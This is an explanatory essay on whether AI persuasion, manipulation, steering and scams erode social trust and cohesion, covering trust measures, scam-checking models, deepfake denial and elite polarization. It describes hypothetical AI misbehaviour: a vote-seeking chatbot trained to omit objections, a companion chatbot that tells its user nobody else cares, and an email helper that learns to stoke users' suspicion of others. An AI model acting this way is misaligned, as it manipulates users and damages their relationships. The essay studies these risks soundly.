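# AI persuasion, behavioural manipulation and scams as causes of declining social trust and cohesion

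## The claim, its terms, and the ways trust is measured

Social trust is people's readiness to rely on others, including strangers and public bodies, without checking on them first. Much of ordinary life depends on it. In *A Blessing and a Curse?*, Robbins (2012) gives the everyday examples of hiring a lawyer, seeing a dermatologist or paying a programmer for a web page while knowing almost nothing about the person. Social cohesion is broader and refers to how far the members of a society trust one another and its institutions, feel they belong to it, and cooperate for common ends.

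Researchers have begun to warn that AI systems could weaken social trust and cohesion. These systems write text, hold conversations, imitate voices and choose what people see online. Researchers worry that they will persuade people, manipulate their behaviour or help criminals defraud them on a scale that makes people trust each other less. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that manipulative AI content "could erode public trust in information systems". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists damage to social cohesion among the harms of AI persuasion. Both describe what could happen. They also concern different things, since a person can stop believing what they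 see on a screen and still trust their neighbours.

### A chain of four links

Spelled out, the claim goes like this:

1. People meet AI persuasion, steering or fraud.
2. It changes what they believe or do.
3. Afterwards they trust other people, or institutions, less.
4. Enough people change in this way to affect society as a whole.

The argument fails if any link fails, and the evidence is concentrated on link 2. Bengio and colleagues cite many experiments on that link, which generally measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after they read AI-written text or talk with an AI. These experiments can show that a chatbot changed someone's view of a tax, but not that the person now thinks less of strangers, because participants weren't asked about that. On link 1, Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams as well documented, though good figures are lacking. In February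 2026, they found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory was widespread, or more effective than what humans write.

AI persuasion could also raise trust as well as lower it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, a language model argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief weakened. Someone who stops believing that their government staged a terrorist attack may well trust that government more.

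Trust can fall by two routes at link 3. A direct effect is a change in trust among people whom someone has deceived or steered. Suppose a man gets a call in what sounds like his daughter's voice, sends money for her bail, and then learns that a criminal had cloned her voice with software. If he trusts people less afterwards, that is a direct effect. An indirect effect is a change in trust among people whom nobody deceived, but who know that it happens to others, or might. For example, the man's neighbour, who never got such a call, hears his story and later hangs up on a nurse who really is calling about her brother.

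The distinction matters a good deal for link 4. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten fall for a scam and their trust in strangers drops by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The town's average falls by 0.2 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. If 900 others hear about the scam and their trust drops by one point each, the average falls by another 0.9 points. A study of victims could therefore find a large effect that hardly matters for the town, while an effect on bystanders too small for most experiments to detect could matter more. For the same reason, fear of AI fraud could lower trust in a place with very little AI fraud.

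### What social cohesion consists of

Researchers often complain that cohesion is hard to define. *The social cohesion investment* (Lalot, Abrams and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition that Chan, To and Chan proposed in 2006. It defines cohesion as how the members of a society relate to one another and to its institutions, as shown in "a set of attitudes and norms" (trust, a sense of belonging, and a willingness to take part and to help) and in the behaviour that expresses them. Social scientists call the ties between people horizontal and the ties between people and the state vertical.

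What the definition leaves out is important too. Burchi, Loewe and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Relationship Between Social Protection and Social Cohesion*, use a close relative of it, with trust, an inclusive identity and cooperation for the common good as its parts, and they keep inequality out on purpose. If inequality were a part of cohesion, unequal societies would be less cohesive by construction, and nobody could test whether the one causes the other. The same trap lies open for AI. A researcher who counted deception online as a component of cohesion would discover that AI deception harms cohesion, and would have discovered nothing. (*Social Cohesion*, a United Nations publication for national statistical offices, makes the related point that an overly broad definition loses its analytical value.)

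Burchi and colleagues also agree with Schiefer and van der Noll's 2017 literature review that cohesion is a trait of communities and countries, not of individuals. This is one reason link 4 needs its own evidence.

To make the concept measurable, Lalot and colleagues take over a model by Bottoni, who tested it on survey data from 29 countries. It has seven parts:

| Relationship | Part | What a researcher can record |
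|---|---|---|
| Person and institutions | Institutional trust | Confidence in government and public bodies |
| Person and institutions | Legitimacy of institutions | Satisfaction with schools, the health service, the government |
| Person and wider groups | Openness | Attitudes to outsiders, often to immigrants |
| Person and wider groups | Participation | Volunteering, donating, signing petitions |
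| Person and person | Interpersonal trust | Agreement that most people can be trusted |
| Person and person | Social support | Feeling that others help and appreciate one |
| Person and person | Density of social relations | Ties with friends, relatives, colleagues |

Different worries about AI belong in different rows. A cloned voice on the phone threatens interpersonal trust, a faked video of a minister threatens institutional trust, and a companion chatbot that takes up someone's evenings would weaken their social relations. But two studies that report a change in "interpersonal trust" may have measured different things. Bottoni places it under relations with family and friends, while the usual survey item asks about people in general, which is close to the opposite. Lalot and colleagues, surveying Britain in the summer of 2020, measured it as trust in other people to obey the pandemic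 restrictions.

The parts of cohesion also do not have to move together. They mostly did in that British survey of 2,924 people. Residents of six English local authorities that had invested in cohesion programmes reported more trust in other people, more trust in politics and warmer attitudes to immigrants than residents of comparison areas, though the comparison cannot show that the programmes were the cause. During the pandemic, however, participation rose while openness fell, at least in places. People across the world set up mutual aid groups for those the virus had hit hardest, but there were also many reports of xenophobic incidents against people of East Asian origin, and some people in Britain blamed ethnic and religious minorities for spreading the disease.

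In social psychology's standard account, people who sort the world into "us" and "them" tend to favour their own side, and rare contact with outsiders lets antipathy towards them persist. So a close-knit group could score very high on support and density of relations but very low on openness. Jenson's *Defining and Measuring Social Cohesion* (2010) cautions that cohesion may lead to exclusion and closed communities. This is a warning, not a measurement, but it is enough to show that a group can become more cohesive without making the society around it more cohesive.

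Horizontal and vertical trust can also diverge. *Social cohesion in contexts of violence against women*, a study of Honduras, treats ties between people separately from trust in institutions because the two may deteriorate differently. Robbins sets out an argument that they work against each other, because where the state regulates markets closely, people come to rely on the regulator instead of one another and trust strangers less. His data, from 74 countries between 1980 and 2009, support this only weakly, since the result depended on which countries and which statistical model he used. Still, the possibility is a problem for any single measure of cohesion. A social media feed that united a political camp against its opponents would raise some measures in the table and lower others, and a composite index would average out these changes.

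### Persuasion, manipulation, steering and fraud

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through threats. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. They call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely in this way to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Manipulation can also work without false statements, for example by frightening an anxious person into a purchase.

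Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and they add that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. The two definitions usually give the same answer. They differ over a case that El-Sayed and colleagues mention, in which a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. This is manipulation under the definition based on psychological weak points, but not under the one based on awareness, because the client can see clearly what the coach is doing. The awareness definition is probably more useful for questions about trust, because what people find out afterwards could change their opinion of others.

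Behavioural steering means using data about people to choose what they see or are told, so that they act in a desired way. It may contain no argument. For example, a video app that identifies and queues the clips that keep a particular teenager watching past midnight makes no claim that anyone could check. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss several of these techniques, including setting a default option and adding a decoy that makes another choice look better. They have little objection to personalisation itself, since giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work is good advice. Personalisation becomes a problem when a system matches a frightening message to a person who is prone to anxiety. Because people seldom see what a system has left out, steering can count as manipulation by the awareness standard even when it uses no false or emotive words.

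A scam, the easiest of these terms to define, is a deception that leads someone to hand over money or access to an account. Criminals use AI as a tool, and the lie can be quite bland. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an email in which a fictitious "research coordinator" invites an academic to join a cybersecurity project. An AI model wrote the email from a profile of the target that an AI had also written.

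Fraud victims usually find out that they were deceived, but someone whom a feed has steered for years may never notice. It is hard to see how influence they haven't noticed could reduce their trust. They may lose trust later, when a journalist explains how feeds work, but then the news story caused the loss rather than the feed. So the most covert influence could be the worst for a person's autonomy and yet, while it stays covert, have little effect on their trust in others.

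El-Sayed and colleagues sort the possible harms of AI persuasion into eight categories: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy, and autonomy. They place harm to social cohesion in the sociocultural category and give three examples. In the first, long engagement with an AI companion leads a user into radicalisation and isolation. In the second, an AI manipulates users into prejudice, or into believing lies about other people or groups. In the third, a romantic AI companion persuades its user that nobody else cares for them as much, to keep them talking.

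The companion example is the most interesting of these because the AI persuades someone to distrust other people, whereas distrust would be a by-product in the other examples. All three concern a person in contact with the AI rather than a bystander, so the map covers only direct effects. Under economic harm, it includes a hypothetical case of personalised scams that cost many people their pensions, but does not cover how the losses affect the pensioners' trust. The map lists possible harms, mostly with invented illustrations. It is useful for deciding what to study, but does not indicate how often any of these harms happen.

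### An honest argument, tuned to win

Definitions like these are useful in awkward cases. In one hypothetical case, a campaign trains a chatbot to win votes for a local transport levy. The developers score thousands of practice conversations by how far the listener's opinion moved, and adjust the model to do more of whatever worked. (This kind of training exists, and Bengio and colleagues report that it can make models more persuasive.) The chatbot tells voters that it is an AI and which side it is on, and everything it tells them about the levy is true.

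The facts are relevant and the reasons are sound, so this appears to be rational persuasion. But the scoring doesn't reward the model for mentioning the best objection to the levy, so the model will probably learn to leave it out. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to AI persuasion. Whether a one-sided selection of true statements "misrepresents information" is a judgement call, and it may depend on whether the audience also hears the other side, as a jury does when opposing barristers give their closing speeches.

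The awareness standard does not settle the matter much faster. The voter knows she is talking to a partisan machine, but she does not know that the order of its points and its friendly remark about her bus route were chosen because they persuaded other people like her. She does not fully understand how she is being influenced, but hardly anyone fully understands why an advertisement works on them.

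It is reasonable to call the chatbot's approach rational persuasion as long as it answers directly when the voter asks for the other side, and manipulation once training has made it evade such questions. One transcript will often not be enough to tell, because a model whose developers only wanted it to inform could have produced the same words. A reviewer would have to look at what the chatbot omits over many conversations.

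El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harms from outcome harms. A process harm comes from the way the influence works, and only manipulation causes it. An outcome harm comes from what follows, and honest argument can cause it as easily as trickery. In their example, good reasons persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, but the person has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. A voter could likewise hear only sound arguments and still end up with a levy she regrets.

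The label may not matter much for trust. A voter who later learns how the campaign tuned the conversation could feel used even though every word was true, while one who never finds out has no new reason to distrust anybody. Only measurement can show which reaction is common.

### Asking people whether they trust

The oldest widely used measure of trust is a single survey question. Interviewers ask whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Researchers treat the share who choose the first answer as the country's level of generalized trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Robbins, who assembled 248 such national figures, acknowledges that the question has critics. He defends it because researchers in many fields use it, which makes studies comparable, and because no other measure appeared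 in all the surveys he needed. He also cites research showing that respondents do think of people they have not met, except perhaps in countries with a Confucian tradition, where "most people" may suggest people closer to them.

The question offers only two answers, so it misses small changes in trust. Someone who goes from quite sure to barely sure that most people are decent will answer the same way both times. The answers are also not opposites, since a person can think most people are honest and still be careful with them. This second defect is serious where AI is concerned. Someone who has just read about cloned voices may switch to "very careful" because she no longer trusts phone calls. The survey would then record a fall in social trust, even though her opinion of people may not have changed.

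Institutional trust scales measure how much confidence people have in named bodies such as the government, the courts, the banks or the news media. They usually offer several answers, from none to a great deal, so they can detect smaller changes than a question with only two answers. Lalot and colleagues describe political trust as a judgement of whether authorities are trustworthy, credible, fair and competent, and associate high trust with voting and obeying the law.

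The weakness of survey questions about trust in institutions is that it's unclear what respondents have in mind. Someone asked about "the government" may be judging the party in office or reacting to last week's news. Averaging across several institutions can also hide a change in the one that matters. A fraud victim whose bank refused a refund might lose all confidence in banks but none in the courts, and a scale that covers only political bodies would miss this.

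Researchers usually measure hostility between political camps with a feeling thermometer. Respondents rate a group from 0 (very cold) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very warm), and affective polarization is the rating of one's own side minus the rating of the other. A voter who gives her own party 75 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 55. If she later lowers her own party's rating to 60, the gap shrinks to 40, so measured polarization falls even though she likes the opposing party no better than before. Looking at the two ratings separately makes this visible. Warmth also differs from trust, since many people dislike the other side's voters but would still expect one of them to return a lost wallet. And a respondent who rates a party may be thinking of its leaders rather than its ordinary supporters.

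### The trust game

Economists prefer to measure trust by watching what people do when money is at stake. The standard tool is the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran a version with 100 points that players could convert into cash. A player, the investor, chooses how many points to send to a partner, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much, if any, to send back. If the investor sends *x* points and gets *y* back, the investor ends with 100 − *x* + *y*.

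Suppose the investor sends 40 of their 100 points and the trustee receives 120. If the trustee returns half, the investor gets 60 back and finishes with 120, a gain of 20, while the trustee keeps 60. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor is left with 60 and the trustee has 120. If the investor sends all 100, the trustee receives 300, and an even split gives each of them 150. An investor who expects the trustee to be purely selfish sends nothing and keeps 100. The trustee then gets nothing, and the 200 extra points that sending everything would have created are never created.

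More generally, if the trustee returns a share *r* of the money received, the investor finishes with 100 + (3*r* − 1)*x*, so sending pays only when the trustee returns more than a third. Now suppose trustees either split evenly or keep everything, and the investor thinks the chance of an even split is *p*. The expected result is 100 + (1.5*p* − 1)*x*, so sending is worthwhile when *p* is above two thirds. An investor who cares only about the average payoff would send everything at *p* = 0.70 and nothing at *p* = 0.65. Real people don't follow this rule so exactly, but it shows how a slight loss of trust in strangers could greatly reduce cooperation when trust is near the threshold.

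The trust game's main advantage over a questionnaire is that it measures behaviour, through the amount sent. But that amount also depends on the sender's generosity and attitude to risk. Someone comfortable with risk sends more than a cautious person with the same opinion of the trustee, and a generous person may send points as a gift. The stakes are small, and in the one-shot version neither player has a reputation to protect, unlike in most dealings with a bank or a colleague.

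It also matters who the trustee is. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a chatbot and told participants that its goal was to maximise its own points, so it is a little odd to treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. Across 2,400 people in six countries, participants sent no more to a more humanlike chatbot than to a machine-like one. Survey answers about trust varied more. They rose with humanlike design among Brazilian participants and fell for one version of the chatbot among Japanese participants, but these national differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country saw each version. Stated trust therefore does not always match trust measured with points at stake. The study also did not measure trust between people. Testing link 3 of the chain would require participants to experience an AI deception first and then play with a human stranger.

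### Trusting, and judging whom to trust

All of these instruments record how much people trust. None, as researchers normally use them, records whether people trust the right ones.

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 phone calls from strangers, of which 90 are genuine and ten are fraudulent. Both used to believe every caller, but after a wave of publicity about AI voices, each turns 20 away. Ana has learned some of the signs of fraud, so she rejects all ten frauds and, by mistake, ten genuine callers. Ben has only become afraid, so he rejects callers more or less at random, turning away about 18 genuine callers and still believing about eight frauds. Both now believe 80 callers in 100, so a survey would probably find the same drop in trust in both. But Ana is much safer than before, while Ben is hardly safer and turns away nearly twice as many genuine callers as she does.

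A fall in measured trust is therefore ambiguous. If fraud has become more common, some of the fall reflects people judging the risk correctly, and a society would be no healthier if everyone kept trusting every caller. But distrust still harms honest strangers, since even Ana hung up on ten of them.

Experimenters can distinguish greater suspicion from better judgement by controlling how trustworthy the partners are. In a trust game, they could match each investor with several trustees whose past behaviour they already know, give the investor some clue to it, and compare the points sent to trustees who share with the points sent to those who keep everything. If an encounter with AI deception lowers both amounts equally, people have become more suspicious, but if it lowers only the amount sent to trustees who keep everything, they have become better judges.

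## Theories of how AI deception could lower trust between people

In the example of the 100 phone calls, Ana did better than Ben because she could learn the signs of fraud. Several theories of how AI might damage trust start from the possibility that these signs will stop working. Others concern recordings, politics and AI assistants. These are theories rather than measurements, but researchers can examine their premises one at a time, and some premises are much weaker than others.

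### Honest strangers under suspicion

People judge strangers partly by clues that are hard to fake. A letter that discusses the details of a job advertisement suggests a serious applicant, because writing one takes time. The argument from cheap deception goes like this:

1. A clue is informative only while dishonest people find it costly to imitate.
2. AI makes many clues, such as fluent prose, a familiar voice or an official-looking document, almost free to imitate.
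3. People who can't tell honest strangers from dishonest ones treat them all according to the average.
4. So honest strangers meet more suspicion, although they have done nothing different.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied something close to the middle steps on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a letter to fit the job. Employers could not see who had used it. Before the launch, freelancers whose letters closely matched the job post were more likely to hear back. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for doing so.

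The study supports steps 2 and 3 much better than step 4, because nobody was committing fraud and an employer can stop reading cover letters closely without thinking worse of the people who send them. Employers also adapted. The correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22%, and Cui and colleagues found no change in how much hiring took place. Newcomers with no track record probably lost out. Freelancer.com already had a reputation score that employers could use, but someone who gets a text from an unknown number has nothing comparable.

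A common reply to the argument is that people were never that trusting. The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason: our ancestors had much to lose from being easy to manipulate, so a short conversation with a source people don't trust shouldn't easily change how they act on important matters. The essay also notes that political canvassing has small effects and that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

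People's vigilance against deception is a good reason to doubt that AI will fool nearly everybody, but a weak reason to doubt that it will reduce trust, because people guard against strangers largely by turning them away. A very vigilant population might lose little money to fraud and still stop answering the phone.

### Reply, check or ignore

A simple model with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to ignore messages from strangers. Replying to a message gains 10 if it is honest and loses 190 if it is a scam, while ignoring it gains and loses nothing. If a share *s* of messages are scams, the average result of replying is 10(1 − *s*) − 190*s*, or 10 − 200*s*. Replying is therefore better than ignoring, on average, only if fewer than 5% of messages are scams.

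People could instead check each message first, for example by looking up the sender. In this example, the check costs 3, catches 90% of scams and never rejects an honest message. One scam in ten still gets through, so the average loss per scam falls from 190 to 19. The average payoff per message is then 10(1 − *s*) − 19*s* − 3, or 7 − 29*s*. This beats blind trust once scams exceed about 1.75% of messages, and it stays above zero until they reach about 24%. This check therefore lets people deal with strangers at almost five times the level of fraud they could bear without it.

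Then scammers start using AI, and the same check catches only 30% of scams. Checking now yields 7 − 143*s*, which is better than blind trust only when *s* is above 5.3%. Both options lose money above that level, so checking is never worthwhile, and contact again stops at 5%.

| Scams among messages | Reply without checking | Check that catches 90% | Check that catches 30% | Best choice before and after the check weakens |
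|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | Reply unchecked, before and after |
| 3% | 4.0 | 6.1 | 2.7 | Check, then reply unchecked |
| 10% | −10.0 | 4.1 | −7.3 | Check, then ignore |
| 30% | −50.0 | −1.7 | −35.9 | Ignore, before and after |

In this model, AI both adds scams and weakens checks, and the weakening of checks may well matter more. With the good check, scams could grow from 2% of messages to 20% and people would still reply to strangers. But with the weaker check, people stop replying even if scams stay at 10%, so the 90 honest senders in every 100 get no answer. The change can also be abrupt, because with these payoffs a check that lowers the payoff by 3 is worth using only if it catches more than about 32% of scams. A slow decline in its accuracy would therefore do limited damage for a while and then make the check useless.

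Scammers could keep going even if almost everyone stopped replying. If a message costs them one cent and a successful scam brings in $190, one success in 19,000 messages covers the cost. Honest senders, who spend time on each message, would probably give up sooner, and scams would then make up an even larger share of messages.

A better objection is that there is more content than people can read. The model depends on the share of scams among the messages people read, and filters remove most scams before anyone reads them. If 50 honest messages and 50 scams arrive and a filter removes 98% of the scams, one scam remains among 51 messages, or about 2%. But the objection holds only if the filter improves as the number of scams grows. If scammers send ten times as many scams through the same filter, ten remain among 60 messages, or about 17%.

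The model's outcome also depends on what share of messages people believe are scams, and that belief may be wrong. If the true figure is 2% and people think it is 6%, they ignore everyone and forgo an average gain of 6 per message. Because they no longer reply, they cannot find out that they were wrong. An indirect effect could therefore arise and last among people who have never encountered a scam.

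If the true share is above 5% and no good check exists, recipients are right to ignore strangers for their own sake, but they don't count what honest senders lose. If an honest sender also gains 10 from a reply, replying is worthwhile for the two sides together until scams reach about 9.5%, leaving out the scammer's profit. Between 5% and 9.5%, each recipient acts sensibly by ignoring strangers, but honest people as a group are worse off than if recipients replied.

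### Trust as less checking

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trusting someone as spending less effort monitoring what that person does, which is close to the model's definition. They simulated a population of players who play about 50 rounds with the same partner, choose each round whether to cooperate, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Checking what the partner did lowers a player's payoff. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, and then checks only one round in four.

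Trusting players remained common even when the effort needed to monitor a partner varied widely, and they increased cooperation where the temptation to cheat was high. They spend less effort on monitoring, and they get into fewer feuds because they overlook some of a partner's honest mistakes. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game with the greatest temptation, players who always cheat became the most common type once monitoring took a lot of effort. This agrees with the reply model, in which cooperation among strangers depends on checks that don't take too much effort.

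Perret and colleagues' simulation also included players who cooperate until their partner relaxes and then cheat every time, and trust still survived. Romance-baiting scams follow the same pattern. A fraudster builds an emotional bond over weeks, then proposes a fake investment. Those weeks of conversation used to take a person's labour, which limited how many victims a fraudster could court at once. A chatbot removes much of that limit. The simulation leaves this out because the effort needed to exploit a partner never falls in the model.

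Perret and colleagues suggest that experimenters measure trust by how often people pay to check. The 3% row of the table shows how this measure can mislead. When the check weakens, the best choice changes from checking to replying unchecked. An experimenter would record this as more trust, although people have only stopped paying for a check that works less well, and they are worse off. The measure would also count someone who ignores every message as trusting, because that person doesn't check either. An experiment would need to record whether people make contact as well as whether they check.

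### Denying a genuine recording

Most of the worry about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings of things that never happened, is that people will believe them, but they can also help liars dismiss real recordings as fake. Chesney and Citron (2018) named this second danger the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. For example, if a bystander films a politician saying something disgraceful, the politician can call the film a fake. The public knows that software can fabricate such a film, so viewers with no quick way to check are left unsure. This can work without anyone making a deepfake, as long as people have heard of them.

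*Deep Fakes* concludes that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. A campaign that teaches people to doubt what they see protects them from fabricated videos, but also makes it easier for people to deny genuine videos that incriminate them. The denial doesn't have to convince everyone to be useful. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. This could delay the trial and force an expensive dispute between experts even if the judges eventually accept the video.

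Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use probability to work out how large the liar's dividend should be. If 300 of 1,000 political recordings in circulation are fake, a detector that flags 70% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings lets through 90 fakes and 665 genuine recordings. A recording that passes therefore has an 88% chance (665/755) of being genuine, and the liar's dividend is the remaining 12%. If the detector flags 90% of the fakes instead, the dividend shrinks to about 4%.

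Even if three in ten recordings were fake, people would gain little by dismissing a real one as fake, because a viewer who reasoned this way would usually still believe the recording. For such denials to work on a large scale, people must either greatly overestimate how common fakes are or want to believe the accused. Chesney and Citron expect the second, because people tend to accept information that suits them and the existence of deepfakes gives them an excuse to do so. Experiments have since tested whether such denials work.

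Darapaneni and colleagues also consider digital signatures, which a camera can attach to a recording to show where it came from. If 90% of genuine recordings carry a signature and forgers cannot imitate it, a signed recording is beyond doubt. But the unsigned recordings that pass the better detector now include only about 67 genuine ones for every 30 fakes, so the chance that such a recording is genuine falls from 96% to 69%. Darapaneni and colleagues think the system should work this way, because a missing signature becomes a warning. However, it also casts suspicion on genuine recordings from witnesses with old phones and from anyone whose messaging app strips the signature out.

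The liar's dividend directly concerns trust in recordings, and only indirectly trust in people. Someone who sees wrongdoers escape blame by denying clear evidence may conclude that cheating goes unpunished and expect more of it from others. This is plausible, but it is a further step that the probability model does not cover.

### Discounting all digital evidence

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, extends the worry from recordings to digital evidence in general. Banks, courts, newspapers and employers accept proofs such as a voice on the phone, an invoice, an identity document or a face on a video call because these used to be expensive to fabricate. AI brings that cost close to zero, while checking remains slow. The paradox is that as AI gets better at producing convincing evidence, institutions that cannot check everything have good reason to give all such evidence less weight,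 even when it is genuine. Ferrara calls the added cost and friction of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax", and warns that societies may come to discount digital evidence altogether.

One case in the paper shows how much people rely on such proofs. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined what appeared to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers. Fraudsters had fabricated the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. Faking a group of people once required accomplices, so seeing several colleagues agree offered some protection against fraud.

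Ferrara also overstates the problem in writing that the cost of verification is heading "toward infinity". The employee could have hung up and called a colleague on a known number, which takes a few minutes. Ferrara recommends similar procedures, such as confirming large payments through a separate channel, and says institutions should rely on how evidence reached them instead of how authentic it looks. In the reply model, a slower check that costs 5 and catches 99% of scams keeps contact worthwhile until scams make up about 42% of messages, compared with 24% for the original check. At the levels of fakery that Darapaneni and colleagues consider, most of what passes a detector is still genuine, so it would not be rational to discount digital evidence altogether.

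So verification is more likely to adapt, but this will burden some people. Ferrara expects the burden to fall on those without lawyers, specialised tools or verified identities. Verification is also hardest when strangers first make contact, because they have no known number to call to check who the other person is. People might rely more on relatives and colleagues whom they can meet in person and less on everyone else. Generalized trust would then decline, while close relationships would stay intact or even strengthen.

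Making AI more honest would not necessarily solve the problem. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) is a simulation study of deception in networks. In the simulations, AI agents that always tell the truth can be easy for deceivers to exploit. Agents that investigate and challenge claims discourage deception by making lying less profitable. This is only a model, but it fits the idea that trust among strangers depends more on effective checks than on having many honest speakers.

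### Splitting a shared view of the world

Personalised persuasion could do damage even if nobody felt deceived. In the past, anyone who wanted to reach millions of people had to tell them all roughly the same thing. AI makes it easy to write a separate message for each small group, fitted to its fears and loyalties. Ferrara argues that public correction then fails, because the people who see the rebuttal are often not the people who saw the claim. Over time, groups could come to believe incompatible accounts of events, each supported by evidence that looks sound to the group that believes it.

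Darapaneni and colleagues make a similar point about promises. Everyone can check whether a candidate kept a promise made to all voters, but a voter who receives a targeted message doesn't know that her neighbour was promised something different. Some voters may receive no messages. In a simulated campaign across India's 543 constituencies, the strategy that won the most seats left 48% of constituencies with little or no contact. After five elections in which the campaign learned from the voters it had reached, that share was 74%.

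*Risks from AI persuasion* describes how such a split could deepen by itself. Movements that work hard to recruit and keep members already tend to grow, and persuasive AI would help them do both. Their members, afraid that a rival's AI might manipulate them or their children, would then avoid any outside content. In the extreme case, society breaks into isolated groups that cooperate badly. Fear of manipulation causes much of this separation, so it could happen even if the rival's AI was not very persuasive.

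Part of the reply here, too, is that people have limited time to take in propaganda, however much of it is produced. *Risks from AI persuasion* notes that past campaigns generally had only minutes of each person's time, and that friends and partners probably influence people far more. Limited attention is therefore a good reason to doubt the effect of a flood of propaganda, but a weak reason to doubt the influence of an AI companion or assistant that someone chooses to spend hours with every week. The essay was written when GPT-3 was a current model, so its estimates of what AI can do are out of date, but this point about attention doesn't depend on them.

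The weakest step in this theory is from disagreement to distrust. Two neighbours can hold different views of a war or a tax and still lend each other tools. For disagreement to reduce trust, each side must also conclude that the other is lying or dangerous, and cheap personalised messages don't necessarily lead people to that conclusion.

### Why a government might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models division as something leaders choose, whereas the theories so far treat it as a by-product. In the model, an elite needs majority support for its policy, can shift public opinion at a cost, and doesn't know which policy it will want next year. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

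In one hypothetical case, 70% of the public supports the policy the elite wants now, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. Moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*², and getting its way is worth 900. If the elite waits, there is a 50% chance it will have to move opinion by 20 points at a cost of 400, so its expected cost is 200. If it moves opinion 10 points towards an even split now, it pays 100 and has a 50% chance of paying another 100 later, for an expected cost of 150. The elite therefore gains by weakening support for a policy it currently favours, because an evenly split public is the cheapest to move in either direction.

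Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and moves it towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. This holds whether the elite's motives are selfish or public-spirited. If AI makes persuasion cheap, a government without serious rivals therefore has a lasting reason to keep the public divided.

The result changes when two opposed elites take turns in power, because an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to capture. The elite in office may prefer a majority so large that it is not worth overturning. With the numbers above, a rival would find a shift of up to 30 points worthwhile, because 30² is 900. That would only bring an 80% majority down to an even split, so a majority of that size is safe. Competition therefore gives elites a reason to build agreement, which supports the common reply that rival persuaders will hold each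 other in check.

But the protection weakens as persuasion gets cheaper. If shifting opinion costs a quarter as much, the rival can afford a shift of 60 points, and no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, low costs push the public back towards an even split even with two elites. Rivalry therefore helps least in the situation that AI is supposed to bring about. (The elites in the model also take turns. Two campaigns that run at the same time might cancel out in their effect on opinion and still leave voters feeling that everyone is trying to work on them.)

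Polarization in this model means only that the public is close to evenly divided on a yes-or-no question. Kunievsky points out that this is different from affective polarization, and a country can split 50–50 over a road scheme without any ill feeling. Likewise, an 80% majority that a government has manufactured to shut out its opponents is cohesive only in a weak sense. Leaders in the model have a motive to use persuasion in ways that could harm cohesion, but whether the harm follows depends on how people treat those who disagree with them.

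### The Cynical Email Helper

AI might also teach people to be suspicious of each other even when no fraudster, liar or politician is involved. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to whole societies, illustrates this with a fictional story, "The Cynical Email Helper". In the story, a company with over a billion users releases a feature that drafts replies to their email and privately explains each draft. When Julia invites a user to a party at 8:00, the helper suggests accepting and asking to come at 9:00. It reminds the user of plans to see Kevin until 8:30, but advises against mentioning them because Julia "might be jealous or offended".

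The company trains the helper on whether users send its drafts. Users send more drafts when the explanation makes them a little nervous, because they feel that the helper is getting them through a tricky situation. The helper therefore learns to point out more and more ways other people could take offence. Users become secretive and anxious, frank messages become rare, and people who seldom see frankness are more easily hurt by it. When someone finally notices the pattern years later, many people have already become too distrustful of others.

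All the advice in the story could be accurate, and Julia might indeed be jealous. The harm comes from what the helper mentions and leaves out, repeated across a billion inboxes. It also reaches people who never use the helper but receive its guarded emails. The helper lowers trust by what it tells people about each other, like the companion chatbot that tells its user nobody else cares. But it doesn't need an emotional bond, and nobody at the company wants the result.

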